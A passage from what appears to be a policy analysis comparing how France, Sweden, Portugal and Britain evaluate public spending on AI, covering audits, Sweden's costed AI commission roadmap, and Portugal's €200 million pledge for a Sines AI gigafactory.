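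The timing of the audits limited their use. The government announced the second phase in 2021 without any overall evaluation of the first, and the auditors' first report came out in April 2023. The auditors asked for shared targets and indicators, which the government introduced in 2024. Officials had great difficulty reconstructing consistent figures for what the first phase had cost.

The third phase began in February 2025, before the second audit was finished. In June 2026 the government announced another €655 million, equal to nearly two thirds of the second-phase budget. A member of parliament contrasted that sum with the auditors' findings on training and adoption in a written question to the minister, according to the Assemblée nationale. If the new money follows the pattern of the first two phases, most of it will go to the uses that already work.

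### Sweden prices a list of measures

Sweden's government appointed an AI commission on 7 December 2023 and gave it until July 2025 to report. The AI Commission (2024) delivered its roadmap early, in November 2024, because its members thought the matter urgent. They used AI to translate the nearly 70,000-word report into English in a few days instead of several weeks.

The roadmap contains 75 proposals on subjects such as education, research, data sharing and digital infrastructure. Slides from the Swedish AI commission (AI-kommissionen) give costs for 28 of them, totalling about 12 billion kronor over five years and 17 billion over ten (about €1.1 billion and €1.5 billion at 11 kronor to the euro). The largest item, a programme of leading research carried out in partnership, would cost 4 billion kronor over five years, a third of the total for that period.

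This is a big programme for a country of fewer than 11 million people. It would cost about €100 per person over five years, compared with about €22 per person for the EU's whole public plan for the gigafactories, including national money and the part that depends on the next budget.

According to the slides, Sweden ranked 25th overall in the 2024 Global AI Index, 21st for infrastructure, 19th for research and 57th for government strategy. Such rankings are crude, but they suggest that compute was not Sweden's worst problem, and leadership costs much less than chips. The commission calls for "leadership and steering" in the same slides.

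A price list makes opportunity cost visible. If the finance minister has 6 billion kronor instead of 12, the research programme alone takes two thirds of it, leaving 2 billion for everything else. But costs alone don't show which measures to drop, because that also depends on what each one would achieve. The list also leaves out the 47 proposals without an estimate. Some of those may be rule changes that cost almost nothing, and they could easily be the best value of all.

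The commission finished before the EU announced the gigafactories in February 2025, so its options did not include a Swedish share in one. Companies now want to include a Swedish site in the Nordic-Baltic bid. The government could ask for the same kind of estimate for this option and compare it with the others.

The Swedish government sends a commission's report to public agencies, local councils and other organisations and invites written replies. Statskontoret, the agency that advises the government on public administration, replied to the AI Commission's roadmap in *Remittering av betänkandet AI-kommissionens Färdplan för Sverige* (2025). It supported clearer direction from ministers on how state agencies use AI and commented on the cost estimates. Göteborgs Stad (2025), the city government of Gothenburg, judged that the investments could raise productivity and make public services more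 efficient. Neither was bidding to host a supercomputer, whereas most of those consulted on the gigafactories had a stake in the outcome.

The government responded with *Handlingsplan för Sveriges AI-strategi*, its action plan for 2026. It says it took most of the plan's measures in 2025 and that they deal with large parts of the commission's proposals. The plan's headings include standardisation, access to data, language models trained on Swedish material, and skills. "Dealing with" a proposal can mean paying for it in full, paying for a small pilot or asking an agency to look into it. Parliament and the public would need a line-by-line comparison of the plan's measures with the 28 costed proposals to learn how much of the 12 billion kronor the government accepted.

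### Portugal decides whether to match

On 25 June 2026 the Portuguese cabinet approved up to €200 million for access time at a gigafactory in Sines. EuroHPC would add the same amount if the bid wins. The Government of Portugal's *AI Gigafactories boost technological sovereignty with a 200-million investment* (2026) puts total investment in the Portuguese part of the project at around €4 billion, so public money would cover about a tenth of it in the first phase. Lusa's *Governo aprova 200 ME para gigafábrica e reforça candidatura ibérica* (2026) reported that Portugal would spread its money over seven years, which works out to about €29 million a year.

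The Portuguese government did weigh some options. It chose to be a customer of the AI gigafactory rather than a shareholder, as ECO News' *Portugal to back AI gigafactory as customer, not owner* (2026) reported. This means it avoids the construction risk but gets no share of the profits. It also preferred hosting a large site to hosting a smaller associated centre, and it wanted to bid with Spain. In late October the two governments still had no agreement on the joint bid, according to Economía Digital.

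These are all choices about how to take part. In its statement on the decision, the Portuguese government says the country needs the site to keep sensitive data under national control and to give small firms, researchers and public offices computing power. It doesn't mention what else €200 million could fund.

The sums for other uses are much smaller. Portugal had invested about €10 million in AI projects in its public administration, out of €25 million announced, Macao News reported. Its national AI agenda for 2026–2030 contains many other measures, including support for basic research and an AI platform for small firms. According to the law firm Andersen's summary, *Portugal Approves National Artificial Intelligence Agenda and 2026–2030 Action Plan* (2026), these measures depend on available funding, with European money to be used first. The cabinet has approved a sum for the gigafactory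 but not yet for the research support or the platform.

Portugal's own estimates make this order look odd. In its agenda, the Government of Portugal expects rapid adoption of AI to add €18–22 billion to national output. Most of that gain would come from firms and public offices using AI, which they can do without a data centre in Sines.

In a document on data centres, the Government of Portugal bases the case for hosting them on added output. It estimates that each extra gigawatt of capacity would add about €8 billion during the first five years of investment, and that operating the sites would add about €16 billion more, which it equates to 5–6 per cent of Portuguese output. The €16 billion looks too high if it is meant as a yearly gain. At the density the gigafactory tender assumes, a gigawatt would power about 670,000 H100-equivalents. If customers rented all of them all year at October's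 price of €2.42 an hour, the owners would take in about €14 billion, and much of that would leave the country to pay for chips and foreign capital. Newer chips would earn more per gigawatt, and the estimate may include effects on other industries, but a government comparing uses of public money would still have to subtract the payments abroad.

Private companies are also building in Sines without waiting for the gigafactory. The Government of Portugal's *Investment in digital highways attracts major AI projects to Portugal* (2025) reports that Microsoft has announced a $10 billion investment in AI infrastructure there. Start Campus, the site's developer, plans an €8.5 billion campus that should double the country's data-centre capacity. The government presents these projects as proof that its policy works, but they also show that investors will put AI computing in Sines without a public promise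 to buy computing hours. The €200 million can add time on the machines for Portuguese researchers and small firms, and perhaps a European operator.

The project's estimated size has also changed. In December 2025 the minister responsible, Gonçalo Matias, put it at around €8 billion, twice the first estimate, according to ECO News' *Government sees investment in AI gigafactory double to €8 billion* (2025). Six months later the official figure for the Portuguese part was back at €4 billion. The state's €200 million stayed the same, so the ratio of total investment to state money that the government could advertise doubled and then halved, without any change in what the public would get.

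EU matching makes a site look cheap to its host country, and it also distorts the choice between uses of public money. Suppose Portuguese users would get all the hours that Portugal pays for and a quarter of those the EU pays for. Portugal's €200 million, matched by the EU, would then buy its own users hours worth €250 million at cost. Skills training or research would have to return more than €1.25 per euro to beat that, even if the hours were worth no more than they cost. Every other use of the money therefore looks a quarter more expensive than it is, because the EU has not offered to match it.

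Besides the €200 million, the government ordered on 4 December 2026 that grid capacity be reserved for "at least one" Portuguese bid, and it wants the network ready by 2028, according to Jornal de Negócios' *Portugal quer rede elétrica preparada para gigafábrica de IA até 2028* (2026). If the reservation keeps a factory waiting, that delay counts against the bid too. Money may not be the main obstacle. Markus Kemper, head of the Luso-German Chamber of Commerce, told the Portuguese press that cheap energy and a European shortage of AI computing would attract German investors, but that he worried about bureaucracy, The Portugal Brief reported. Faster permits would help every data centre in the country, with or without an EU award.

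### Four methods, three questions

| Method | Did it price the alternatives? | Did it state what would happen otherwise? | Did anyone revisit the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business case (Britain) | Required, but only for ways of meeting the same need | Required | Yes, in 2024 and 2025, when the budget changed |
| Audit (France) | No; it compared plans with spending | No | Yes, in 2023 and 2025, after the next phase had been announced |
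| Expert commission (Sweden) | Costs for 28 of 75 proposals | Mainly as a warning about falling behind | Yes, through consultation and an action plan |
| Matching an EU offer (Portugal) | Only different ways of taking part | No; it cited private projects as successes | Not yet; the pledge lapses if the bid loses |

The British method is the strictest on paper, and the only one that requires officials to describe what would happen without the project. It had little effect on the Edinburgh computer, which ministers cancelled in August 2024 and revived in June 2025 for budget reasons. Even a convincing business case doesn't guarantee funding, and a government that has money to spend on growth can find a case to justify it. The method would matter more if the Treasury published the business case for each large compute project along with the decision. Outsiders could then see whether the ranking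 of options had changed between the two Edinburgh decisions or only the budget had.

Sweden came closest to comparing different uses of money, since its roadmap covered research, education, data and infrastructure in one document. The roadmap gave rough estimates of costs but none of benefits, which would also have been rough. Giving even a range for benefits would have required the commission to say whether it thought a krona spent on research was worth more than one spent on training, and the agencies would have had something more useful to debate.

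Audits give the best evidence of what governments did with the money. French auditors found that the state had neglected training for seven years. But auditors also need something to measure against. In France they could count institutes, doctorates and start-ups, but the state had never recorded how many firms would have adopted AI without help. If governments decided before spending what auditors should be able to check later, the next audit could assess the programme's results as well as its accounts. For a gigafactory, auditors could check the share of access time that researchers and small firms used in the first year, and what they would have paid for it elsewhere.

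Portugal's method takes the least effort and is probably the most common, because most governments that support a gigafactory bid are responding to the same EU offer. A small country can't design a European programme on its own, and a conditional promise to buy computing hours is a cautious way to join one. But the EU made its offer without comparing the options, so if each government considers only whether to accept, nobody compares them.

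Lack of time is a weak reason for governments not to compare their options. Sweden's commission priced 28 measures in less than a year, and France's auditors took about nine months from opening their inquiry to publishing the results.
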